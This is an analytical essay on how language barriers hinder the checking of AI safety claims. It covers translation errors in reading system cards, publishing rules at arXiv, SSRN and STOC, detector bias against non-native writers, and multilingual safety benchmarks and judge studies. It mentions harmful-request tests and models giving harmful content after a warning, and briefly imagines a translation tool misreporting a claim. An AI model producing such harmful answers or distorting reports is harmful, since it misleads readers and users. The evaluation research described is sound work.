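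The papers being translated or summarized may also be written less cautiously than they used to be. *SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts from machine-learning conferences before and after LLMs came into use. Hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" were as common as before. The drop is consistent with LLM editing removing hedges, though authors may also have changed how they write.

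### One safety sentence in four versions

A hypothetical system card contains the sentence "In our tests, the model rarely complied with harmful requests (below 1 percent)." The sentence has a condition ("in our tests"), a hedge ("rarely") and a number. The researcher in Recife reads it through an AI tool, which could plausibly produce any of the altered versions below.

| What she reads, put back into English | What changed | What would prove it wrong |
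|---|---|---|
| In our tests, the model rarely complied with harmful requests (below 1 percent). | Nothing | A repeat of the company's tests with a clearly higher rate, or a mistake in its counting |
| The model does not comply with harmful requests. | The condition, hedge and number are gone | A single harmful answer |
| The model rarely complies with harmful requests (below 1 percent). | The condition is gone, and the tense is now present | A rate clearly above 1 percent in any language |
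| In our tests, the model rarely complied with harmful requests (below 1 percent), but this does not show that it is safe in general use. | The tool has added a reservation | Nothing she can easily test, because the company seems to have conceded the point |

Suppose that the company is right and the true rate is 0.5 percent, in Portuguese as well. If she reads the second version and sends 300 harmful requests, the chance that she gets at least one harmful answer is

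1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 percent

She would probably announce that the claim is false when it is true. The company could answer by quoting its own sentence, and readers might take her next objection less seriously.

To have good evidence against the third version, she would need at least seven harmful answers out of 300. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, seven or more would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, which is below the usual 5 percent limit, but six or more would occur about 8 percent of the time. Seven harmful answers in Portuguese would be well worth publishing, because they would show that the company's result doesn't extend to Portuguese. But the original sentence doesn't include a claim that it does, so she would be wrong to accuse the company of misreporting its tests.

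If she read the fourth version, she might not run any test, because she would assume the company had already admitted the weakness she had in mind. The English text contains no such admission. This mistake is the hardest to discover because she never raises an objection that someone could show to be wrong.

### Finding a claim and refuting it

A flawed translation is much better than none for finding a claim. To choose which three pages of a 200-page report to study, a reader needs to know what each page is about, and she could learn that from any of the four versions. She could then read those three pages slowly in English instead of working through the whole report.

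Translation errors do disproportionate harm when a reader is trying to refute a claim, because refutation depends on the claim's exact words. Suppose that a tool mistranslates 5 percent of the sentences in a report, and that 40 percent of the mistranslated sentences look wrong to an expert, compared with 2 percent of the correctly translated ones. In a report of 1,000 sentences, the expert would question 20 mistranslated sentences and 19 others, so about half of the sentences she questioned would be mistranslations. Lothar Meyer, for example, criticized Mendeleev for a word that a student had chosen in translation.

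She can avoid most of these false alarms by checking each suspicious sentence against the original before she objects, which takes minutes. Publishing both texts side by side makes this easier. *Breaking down language barriers to reduce information privilege in scholarly communication* (Bowker, Amano and Burton-Jones, 2026) describes a conference where an AI tool displayed a live English transcript of each talk and translations into more than 60 languages.

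Readers can look up a sentence that seems suspicious, but not a detail that the summary leaves out, such as which languages a company tested. A full translation is less likely to omit such details, though it takes longer to read. Very short summaries carry the greatest risk of omission, and they don't always save effort. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that LLMs' one- or two-sentence summaries of papers varied greatly in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts.

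### Using one AI system to read about another

A person who reads a safety report through an LLM relies on the same kind of system the report describes. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries stayed closest to the originals. If the researcher in Recife took that advice, she would be using Anthropic's model to read Anthropic's claims about its models. If the model tended to overstate how well safeguards work, that fault could affect both its behavior and her reading of the card.

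None of these studies tested whether a model treats its own developer's claims more favorably. It might, since LLMs tend to rate text like their own more highly. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries when they used LLMs as judges. A simple experiment would give several models the same safety report under different company names and compare the summaries.

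Using a model from another company removes this conflict of interest but not the errors that models have in common. Suppose that each of two models misreports one sentence in ten. If their errors were independent, both would misreport one sentence in a hundred. If the second model misreported half of the sentences that the first did, both would misreport one in twenty. Models do seem to behave alike. The three in *Faithful by Design* had broadly similar patterns of error, and Liu and colleagues found that different companies' models wrote in much the same style. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have each read the page.

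A bilingual colleague is a better check. She only needs to compare the few sentences that an objection depends on with the English text, including any conditions, hedges and numbers. Readers of Portuguese can usually find such a colleague. Speakers of languages with few researchers may not be able to, and translation tests provide the least evidence about those languages.

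## Publishing rules made in response to AI, and AI-text detectors

A reader who has checked a doubtful sentence against the English original still needs somewhere to publish her objection. Between the fall of 2025 and the fall of 2026, several venues where AI researchers publish changed their rules, mainly because AI tools had helped authors produce more papers than volunteers could screen. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Conferences are under the same pressure. ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, which STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, published to justify its own new rules.

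### English as a condition of posting

On November 21, 2025, arXiv announced that it would require a full English version of every paper, not just the abstract. The rule took effect on February 11, 2026. Authors can still post a paper in Portuguese, but the English version has to come first. They don't have to pay a translator. Slator, a news site about the translation industry, quotes arXiv as accepting automated translations "as long as their content is faithful to the original paper".

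SSRN went further and, since December 1, 2025, has refused all non-English submissions, "including those accompanied by an English title or abstract". Its notice, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, cites a sustained rise in submissions and "significant research integrity challenges". An author can submit an English translation of her paper, but the notice doesn't provide for posting the original beside it. This matters in law, one of SSRN's main subjects. For example, a Brazilian lawyer who doubts that a developer's safety claims satisfy Brazilian law has to quote statutes whose exact wording is in Portuguese.

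The researcher in Recife could probably comply with arXiv's rule. An LLM can translate her paper in minutes, and she reads English well enough to check the translation, though slowly. Someone who reads no English can't confirm that the translation is faithful. According to Slashdot, Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council when it made the rule, advised authors to verify AI translations, which he called "good but not good enough".

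The rule may also help critics. Few of the people who can correct a system card would read an objection written only in Portuguese. If a critic posts both versions, the developer can read the English, Brazilian colleagues can read the Portuguese, and a bilingual reader can check whether a strange sentence came from the translation.

Feder (2026), in *Physics Today*, reports both sides of the dispute. About 300 volunteers check that arXiv's submissions are suitable scientific papers, a much lighter check than peer review. Wijers said that moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read, and that papers in English reach more people. When he moderated astrophysics papers, he spent about 30 seconds on each and could spare no more than half an hour a day. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said the intent was "to encourage more foreign-language papers", because moderators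 could now assess them in translation.

Within weeks, the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback. Many came from French mathematicians, who still have a tradition of publishing in French. One 2005 algebraic geometry paper in French has 1,212 citations. Opponents wrote that the rule "raises further barriers to participation in science and mathematics" and that "important articles will be read in any language". Several offered to moderate papers in other languages, and others suggested that moderators run the translation software themselves. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's science advisory council, replied that authors should control how their own work is presented.

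Judging by the numbers in Feder's article, the existing papers in other languages were probably a small part of the workload. arXiv was receiving roughly 24,000 submissions a month, and about 1 percent of them, or 240, were not in English. At 30 seconds each, a moderator who knew the languages could have screened them all in two hours. Even at five minutes each to translate and skim, they would have taken 20 hours a month, or four minutes per volunteer. The defense is stronger if the rule is treated as a precaution, because LLMs can write worthless papers in any language, and people submitting them could have used a language that moderators don't read to get past the screening.

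Lepp and Sarin argued against English-only publishing in AI in *A global AI community requires language-diverse publishing* (2024), before arXiv changed its rule. They treat researchers' reliance on machine translation as a symptom of exclusion, not a cure. They want conferences to operate in the languages of the host country, reviewers to stop judging whether a paper's language is appropriate, and authors to be able to publish in several languages. These changes would let more people contribute, but someone looking for failed replications would have to search in more languages or trust a translation.

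Wijers did not expect arXiv's rule to be permanent. He thought the site might be able to translate papers on the spot in five years or so. No study has yet measured the rule's effect on authors who write in other languages. A count of bilingual papers before and after February 2026 would show whether they became more common, as Sigurðsson intends, or authors stopped writing in their own language.

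### Arguments without experiments, and authors without contacts

In the fall of 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers (which argue for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv does not consider this a new rule, because such papers were never an official category and moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social impact of technology, are unaffected.

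Critiques often take the form of position papers. The researcher in Recife can send a model 300 requests in Portuguese and post a research paper on the results without waiting for peer review. But if she argues that tests in seven other languages can't support a claim about Portuguese, moderators could classify her text as a position paper. She would then have to get it through peer review before posting it, even if her argument is correct and needs no experiment.

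That takes time. STOC, for example, announces its decisions 13 weeks after its submission deadline, while Anthropic replaced the model described in its September card after ten weeks. A critic who writes slowly in English needs extra weeks before she can submit. She can post on a blog or in a general repository instead, but she won't reach arXiv's readers there. The Stanford Digital Repository offers to post such papers immediately for Stanford authors, but most critics elsewhere don't have that option.

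SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, temporarily had a stricter rule. For about three months from November 2025, it rejected papers about AI models, including tests of them, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). The pause eased the moderators' workload and gave SocArXiv time to write a policy. During those months, it would also have rejected the experiment in Portuguese, however good the paper's English.

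arXiv has also made it harder to post a first paper. Before January 21, 2026, a newcomer needed only an email address at a reputable academic or research institution. Now an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse her, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The purpose is to stop fraudulent submissions. Some newcomers are exempt. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, an author may get automatic endorsement if she has an institutional address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

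An arXiv endorser confirms that a paper suits the field and that its author knows the basics, but doesn't have to verify the results. Endorsers must have posted enough papers on arXiv in the past five years, and arXiv advises newcomers to ask someone they know. A researcher with ten papers in Portuguese-language journals and none on arXiv counts as a newcomer. If she works in Recife, she can probably find a colleague who qualifies, but in a country with few computer scientists she may have to write to a stranger in English. If LLMs are replacing the co-authors abroad who used to help with English, fewer newcomers will know a suitable endorser.

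### Bans for unchecked text, and a monthly limit

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who post AI output without checking it. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation", according to his statement quoted by 404 Media. His examples were references to papers that don't exist and remarks that the model left in the text, such as an offer to make changes. After the year, a banned author must get new papers accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them. But Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this condition in some cases, depending on the offense, and typically lifts it after three such papers.

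This standard is fairer to second-language authors than a ban on AI-sounding prose, because it concerns carelessness rather than style. It could still be unfair to some of them. An LLM may introduce its translation with a remark like "Here is the English version", which a slow reader of English is more likely to overlook. It may also translate the titles in the reference list. A moderator who searches for the English title of a Portuguese article may find nothing, as Amano did with most of his own Japanese papers, and conclude that the LLM invented the article. An author can avoid this by keeping the original titles and adding links.

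Specialists in research integrity disagree about how well the ban will work. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes it as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell fake research, and notes that authors can appeal. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University points to a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references on four preprint servers in 2025. arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they can pursue only a fraction of offenders, the ban's effect on second-language authors will depend partly on how they choose whom to investigate, and no study has yet measured that.

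Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count toward the limit. She objects that arXiv is limiting the flow of science to fit its volunteers' time, when AI tools let honest researchers work much faster. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

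This rule will hardly affect a critic with one objection to post. It applies regardless of her prose, topic or contacts, and it could help her if moderators spend less time on prolific authors. The limit could be a problem for a research group whose member with the best English submits everyone's papers.

### Explaining a paper on video

STOC's organizers worry about authors who don't understand their own papers. People can now use AI tools to make progress on important open problems without being able to explain the result or say why the problem matters. The program committee therefore adopted several experimental rules for the 2027 conference. Authors must give their names, appear on no more than five submissions, post each paper on arXiv and record a 20- to 30-minute talk about it. Because papers must be on arXiv, its rules on English and endorsement also affect who can submit to STOC.

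STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to be visible and give the talk in person. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording. Reviewers mainly judge the written paper and don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", without considering the paper's technical merits.

The committee has good reason to want something other than text, because an LLM can write a clear explanation for an author who doesn't understand the work. A written explanation therefore no longer proves much. Speaking for half an hour is harder to fake, but it also tests spoken English. An author who knows her proof thoroughly but struggles to find words may appear not to understand it.

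AI can help her less with the talk than with the paper. STOC's call for papers lets authors use LLMs for minor copy-editing without disclosing it, but no AI may speak for them. Preparing the talk will probably also take her longer, as it did for the non-native speakers in Amano's survey. It is unclear whether her accent will affect how reviewers judge her, because experiments on accent and belief have had conflicting results and none used technical talks.

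Neither the committee's explanation nor its video instructions mention second-language speakers or accents. Some rules make the task easier, since production quality doesn't count, a team can choose its most fluent speaker, and the permission to use AI in production seems to cover subtitles. An author can also email the committee's chair to request an exception to any policy, but a solo author who struggles with spoken English would have to justify her request. The committee could have made that unnecessary by telling reviewers to ignore accent and grammar.

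The committee's reasons for ending anonymity include that authors should stand behind their work and that reviewers without conflicts of interest are easier to find when the authors are known. But naming authors also reveals their surnames and universities, and acceptance rates at *Science* and *Science Advances* differed by both. Reviewers may rely more on such cues when they are short of time, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

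STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so nobody can yet measure the effect of these rules by language or country. Because the list of submissions is public, outsiders can then calculate acceptance rates for different groups of authors. To compare these with the rates under anonymous review, they would also need the committee's records of rejected papers from earlier years.

FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has loosened its rules on AI-generated text. In 2026 it banned LLM-generated text but allowed help with grammar and fluency if authors disclosed it. For 2027, authors may use generative AI to create content if they disclose it appropriately and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). So a critic could draft her argument in Portuguese and have an LLM write the English. But the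 disclosure may count against her if FAccT's reviewers distrust ChatGPT-like prose, as some ICLR reviewers said they did.

### How detectors treat second-language writers

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether an LLM wrote a text. Many early ones measured how predictable each word was, because LLMs tend to choose likely words, but so do people with a small English vocabulary. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth graders. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the rate fell to about 12 percent.

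Detectors were also less accurate on machine-translated text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and others. Accuracy was 96 percent on text that people had written in English, but 76 percent on text that people had written in another language and a machine had translated into English. An author who uses machine translation to meet arXiv's English requirement may therefore make her paper more likely to look AI-generated. Since she wrote the argument herself, whether a flag would be a mistake depends on whether the editor is checking for machine-generated ideas or machine-generated wording.

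Neither test shows how often current detectors misclassify research papers. Exam essays are short and simple, and both detectors and LLMs have changed since the tests. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector, trained on GPT-4's rewrites, missed almost all the text from OpenAI's later models. A publisher could measure how often its detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on papers from before ChatGPT, which LLMs can't have written, and comparing the results by the authors' country. The comparison would only roughly measure the effect on second-language writers, and it would not cover newer writing habits.

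arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, according to CERN Courier, but suspends authors only on the stronger evidence that Dietterich described. A false alarm should therefore lead to a delay and a closer look, not a ban. No study has yet measured how often the algorithm holds up honest papers by second-language authors. Sigurðsson says that testing such tools takes a lot of work and that they soon become outdated.

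Human judgment may not solve the problem. Morgenstern and colleagues studied 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on text they believed was AI-generated, along with survey answers from 74 students in Vermont. The students suspected AI when prose was neutral and unemotional, while the editors suspected it when prose was enthusiastic. The researchers concluded that people often react to writing that seems out of place in its context. Formal textbook English in a casual forum post could therefore raise suspicion. The study did not check which texts were AI-generated, and three editors placed 70 percent of the tags, so it is better evidence of why people suspect AI than of how often they are wrong.

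### How a small difference in errors adds up

Suppose a journal bans papers written entirely by AI. It receives 5,000 papers from native English speakers and 5,000 from non-native speakers, and 2 percent of each group break the rule. Its detector catches 90 percent of the violations. Among papers that follow the rule, it wrongly flags 1 percent of those by native speakers and 3 percent of those by non-native speakers. These rates are hypothetical.

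| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that break the rule | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Honest papers | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Of these, flagged | 49 | 147 |
| Share of flagged papers that are honest | 35% | 62% |

The last row comes from this formula:

share of flagged papers that are honest = honest papers flagged ÷ all papers flagged

The detector correctly clears 97 percent of honest papers by non-native speakers, yet most of the non-native speakers it flags have done nothing wrong, because honest papers greatly outnumber those that break the rule. If 10 percent of papers broke the rule instead of 2 percent, the share of flagged papers that are honest would fall to 9 percent for native speakers and 23 percent for non-native speakers. An editor can't interpret a flag without knowing roughly how common violations are.

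The errors also accumulate over a career. If the risk is independent for each paper, an honest author of 20 papers has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag at the lower error rate and a 46 percent chance at the higher one. In practice, the flags would probably fall on fewer people, because an author whose style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again.

Better detectors would not solve the problem if editors treated any AI-written text as misconduct. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that biomedical papers from outside the mainly English-speaking countries are about twice as likely to have been written with an LLM's help. Even a perfect detector would therefore flag them about twice as often, and many of their authors would only have used the LLM to correct their grammar, which arXiv and STOC both allow. An invented reference is better evidence of carelessness,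 and an editor can usually confirm that it is invented if she searches for the title in its original language.

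## Who can check AI safety claims outside English

To check a developer's claim that a model is safe in 14 languages, someone has to find out what the developer tested in each language, whether the questions made sense to its speakers, and who decided that the answers were harmless. Most of the documents with this information are in English, and most of the underlying research is about English.

### The language gap in safety research

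In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) measured the language gap, the difference between safety research's coverage of English and its coverage of other languages. They searched papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading society for research on AI and human language, and found nearly 300 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They discarded the 28 percent unrelated to LLM safety and recorded which languages the rest studied.

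| Year | English only | Another language or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Over the five years, 169 of 218 papers, or 78 percent, studied only English. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, and it did grow in number of papers, from 5 to 83. The English-only share hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, and the earlier years have too few papers to show a trend.

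The search words may exaggerate the gap. A study of hate speech in Hausa may not use the word "safety" because its authors think of it as content moderation, and much of the work on African languages is of this kind. The choice of conferences has the opposite effect. Yong and colleagues picked ACL because they believed its papers cover more languages than those at ICLR and other large AI conferences, so AI safety research as a whole is probably even more focused on English. Their sample excludes research published in Chinese or Japanese journals.

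Of the English-only papers, 50.6 percent never mention that they studied English, while every paper on another language names it. A reader in Recife who sees that a method "reduces harmful answers" may have to look up the training and test data, as Yong and colleagues did, to learn that nobody tried it in Portuguese. Authors already state the languages they studied on a private submission form, and Yong and colleagues suggest that ACL make those answers public.

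Developers' reports had a similar gap in early 2025. Of 24 top-ranked models with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and testing in more than one language. Anthropic's September card reports tests of harmful requests in seven languages, but the number of languages is little evidence of how good the test was in each.

### An audit, one language at a time

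In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined the datasets that researchers and developers commonly cite as evidence of multilingual coverage. They focused on Hausa, a major West African language with little digital data; Swahili, which has somewhat more; and French, which has a great deal. They followed citations and ran targeted searches, and found 21 resources on harmful content or on models' resistance to misuse. They count these as 20 datasets because one study only retested another's questions.

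They then assessed each language within a dataset separately, which gave 25 "slices" (seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French). For each slice they filled in 31 fields, such as how the text was produced, who labeled it, and whether the license permits reuse. They compared the paper's methods section and tables with the dataset's web page and, where possible, with the released files. They rated six kinds of gap on a scale from none to severe.

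Three datasets had missing Hausa data or documentation. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the release contains 300. The page for a second dataset lists 17,150 labeled tweets in a folder that doesn't exist. For a third dataset, three versions of the paper all omit the number of items.

Other datasets were less independent or less reliable than they looked. Four Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets under different labels, so they don't provide independent tests of a model. Only 6 of the 25 slices have a figure for how well their labelers agreed. The lowest, for a set of Kenyan posts, was a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The auditors don't blame the labelers, who were local fact-checkers. They suspect that the categories, which came from a comparison of several countries, didn't match distinctions that Kenyans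 make.

The auditors also sorted the material into six kinds of harm. French and Swahili each had text originally written in that language for four of the six, and Hausa had it for two. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had any such text on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had nothing on self-harm even in translation. People often speak about these subjects indirectly, so questions translated from English are likely to miss how a distressed Hausa speaker would talk about them.

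The gaps depend on local researchers' interests as well as on how much data a language has. Swahili, unlike French, has original material on political misinformation, because researchers collected it around a Kenyan election. Where Hausa labelers reported their agreement, they agreed with each other more than Swahili labelers did.

Onuoha and colleagues did not examine any company's system card. They show that the evidence behind multilingual claims is often weak for individual languages, but this does not prove that a given claim is false. Only one person rated each slice, which they admit is close to a fault they criticize in others. They also had no native speakers check how they sorted the harms. Much of the audit depended on reading English papers closely and opening files, so someone who knows no Hausa can discover that 686 items are missing. Judging the quality of the other 300 requires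 a Hausa speaker.

### Ten African languages by way of English

The auditors' most direct comparison of Hausa and Swahili comes from *UbuntuGuard*, a dataset that Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built to test guardian models, which monitor conversations with an AI system and flag anything that breaks a set of rules. For an earlier Google project, 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, had written questions about local risks. Abdullahi and colleagues had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for each of some of the English questions. Two other LLMs then wrote pairs of conversations, with one conversation in each pair following the rules and the other breaking them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages.

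An AI scored the translations in the test set from 0 to 100. To choose a pass mark, the team asked one native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba to read 20 examples, then set the mark at 70. The Hausa rules averaged 66.37 and the Swahili rules 93.30. Onuoha and colleagues treat this as strong evidence because the same process produced worse material in Hausa. They write that the substandard Hausa material was released anyway.

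The difference between Hausa and Swahili is real, but UbuntuGuard's tables show that the auditors overstate how much bad Hausa text remained in the test. The Hausa average dates from before the team removed every test example whose rules or conversation scored too low. This cut the Hausa test set from 468 examples to 278 and the Igbo one from 388 to 98, while Swahili kept all 435. The team also dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka. The auditors' criticism fits the training data better, because the team scored only the test set to save money, so no one filtered the 1,656 Hausa training examples by quality.

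The table shows F1 scores for five of the 15 models on the filtered test. F1 penalizes both false alarms and missed violations, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
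| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse with everything in an African language than with everything in English. PolyGuard, the exception, did poorly in both. A buyer who saw only the English results would expect far better protection than a Yoruba speaker would get. Some of the drop may come from translation errors that the filter missed rather than from the models. The experts' knowledge also reached the African-language versions only through English, so the test covers local subjects but doesn't show how people would ask about them in Hausa or Igbo.

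### What a translated test measures

Translating an English test is the quickest way to cover another language, but the results are easy to misread. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) used a translation program to put 100 harmful requests from a standard English test into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), answered the requests in all six languages. Another model labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

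A quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. From these results, a developer could have reported that the model respects copyright better in Yoruba than in English. Gaikwad concluded that the category measured ability rather than safety and left it out.

On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other five languages, or 9.3 percent. Gaikwad calculates a probability of 0.0013 that chance alone would produce such a difference. This treats the 375 requests as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages, and one troublesome request could count five times. Comparing one language at a time with English avoids the problem. In Swahili, eight requests drew unsafe answers, and none of them did in English.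 If language made no difference, each of the eight would have been equally likely to fail in English instead, and the probability that all eight failed in Swahili would be

(1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4 percent

For Tagalog, with five unsafe answers, the same calculation gives about 3 percent. The gap is therefore probably real for this model if the labels are right, but no native speaker checked them. Gaikwad thinks the true gap is larger, because translation removes slang and local references that people would use. But the labeling program could have mislabeled clumsy sentences as unsafe, which would make the true gap smaller.

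Gaikwad argues more broadly that translating a list of harms can't reveal harms missing from it. Medicine had a similar problem with pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on light-skinned people would not have exposed the fault. Developers can fix problems as users report them, but Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents rely mainly on English-language news, so harms elsewhere are less likely to be recorded.

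Few tests start from the language itself. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and classified only 8 of the 37 as fully native in origin. Of the safety benchmarks, 18 made no allowance for dialects or for the mixing of languages that is normal in much of Africa and Asia. (Mustafa also mentored the authors of the audit, so the two studies are not entirely independent.)

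They also warn against averaging scores across languages. On one Singaporean test, a guardian model called WildGuard had an F1 of 78.9 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3 in Tamil. Which model looks safer can depend on whether average or worst-language scores are compared. Yong and colleagues reanalyzed older results in ten languages and found that ChatGPT averaged 85.6 for harmlessness and Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.2. But in each model's worst language, ChatGPT scored 62.6 and PaLM 2 scored 70.1.

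### Human and AI judges

Someone also has to grade the answers, and developers increasingly use an LLM for this because it can grade thousands in languages that nobody on the team reads. Government institutes have tested how well this works. According to UK AISI (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

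*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's second joint exercise, which covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override safeguards. An LLM judged whether each answer was acceptable. The participating institutes then had people judge the answers in languages they knew, and the results used these human judgments. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though English did worse on privacy.

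The AI and human judges disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. In the other four languages they disagreed on 5 percent or less.

Disagreement of 19 percent may sound tolerable, but most answers were harmless. On average, people accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. A program that approved every answer without reading it would have disagreed with them about

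(14.9 + 26.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 21 percent

of the time. Unless people accepted far fewer answers in Japanese than in other languages, the AI judge was hardly more useful there than automatic approval. It most often went wrong when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway.

The human judges also sometimes needed to know more than the language. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, used a translation written for Hong Kong but judged answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was useless because the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada.

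The third exercise tested agents, LLMs that carry out tasks with tools such as email. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of private information in each of nine languages. This exercise added Hindi and no longer included Cantonese or Malay. One AI judge's ratings differed from people's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent. The averages were about 23 and 28 percent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

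Agents' actions are harder to judge than chat answers, which explains part of the increase. The organizers had also stopped putting the AI's verdicts on the human judges' main worksheet, to avoid influencing them. If the verdicts swayed the human judges in the second exercise, its disagreement rates are too low. The AI judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a developer can't correct the error with the same adjustment in every language.

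Two other studies are more favorable to AI judges. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers in English and South Asian languages. The average kappa between people and GPT-4o across languages was 0.63, which is fairly good, though an average can hide a bad result in one language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found nearly the same agreement in English (0.66), Korean (0.63) and Chinese (0.65), but it had one annotator per language, who rated the quality of answers rather than their safety. Adding AI judges may not help, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different models disagree substantially about what is safe, in many languages, even when each is fairly consistent with itself.

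People who know the language are therefore still needed. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reached the same conclusion from earlier tests, in which such people found errors in the automated results. The network chose languages that its members could read. Neither exercise included Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese or Hausa.

### Official reports and system cards

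The network tested models in Japanese and Korean but published its full findings in English, including the chapters on those two languages. Japan AISI announced the reports in Japanese and English and linked to the English documents. Korea AISI linked to English reports and posted a short Korean summary that mentions imperfect translation and the limits of automatic scoring. Someone who reads only Korean can learn the main conclusions but not how often the AI judge was wrong in Korean.

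System cards from the leading American developers are in English too. The International AI Safety Report, a broad review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has authors from many countries but is written in English. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the report calls multilingual safety an underdeveloped area of research. Translating such a report helps officials who need its conclusions, but a reader who doubts one of them still has to go to the cited studies, most of which are in English.

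### Chinese research in English, and English reviews of a Chinese model

English-speaking researchers also face a language barrier when the evidence is in Chinese. Georgetown's CSET translates Chinese policy documents, and Concordia AI, an organization in Beijing, publishes English reports on AI safety work in China. But Chinese researchers often write up their own technical work in English for international conferences.

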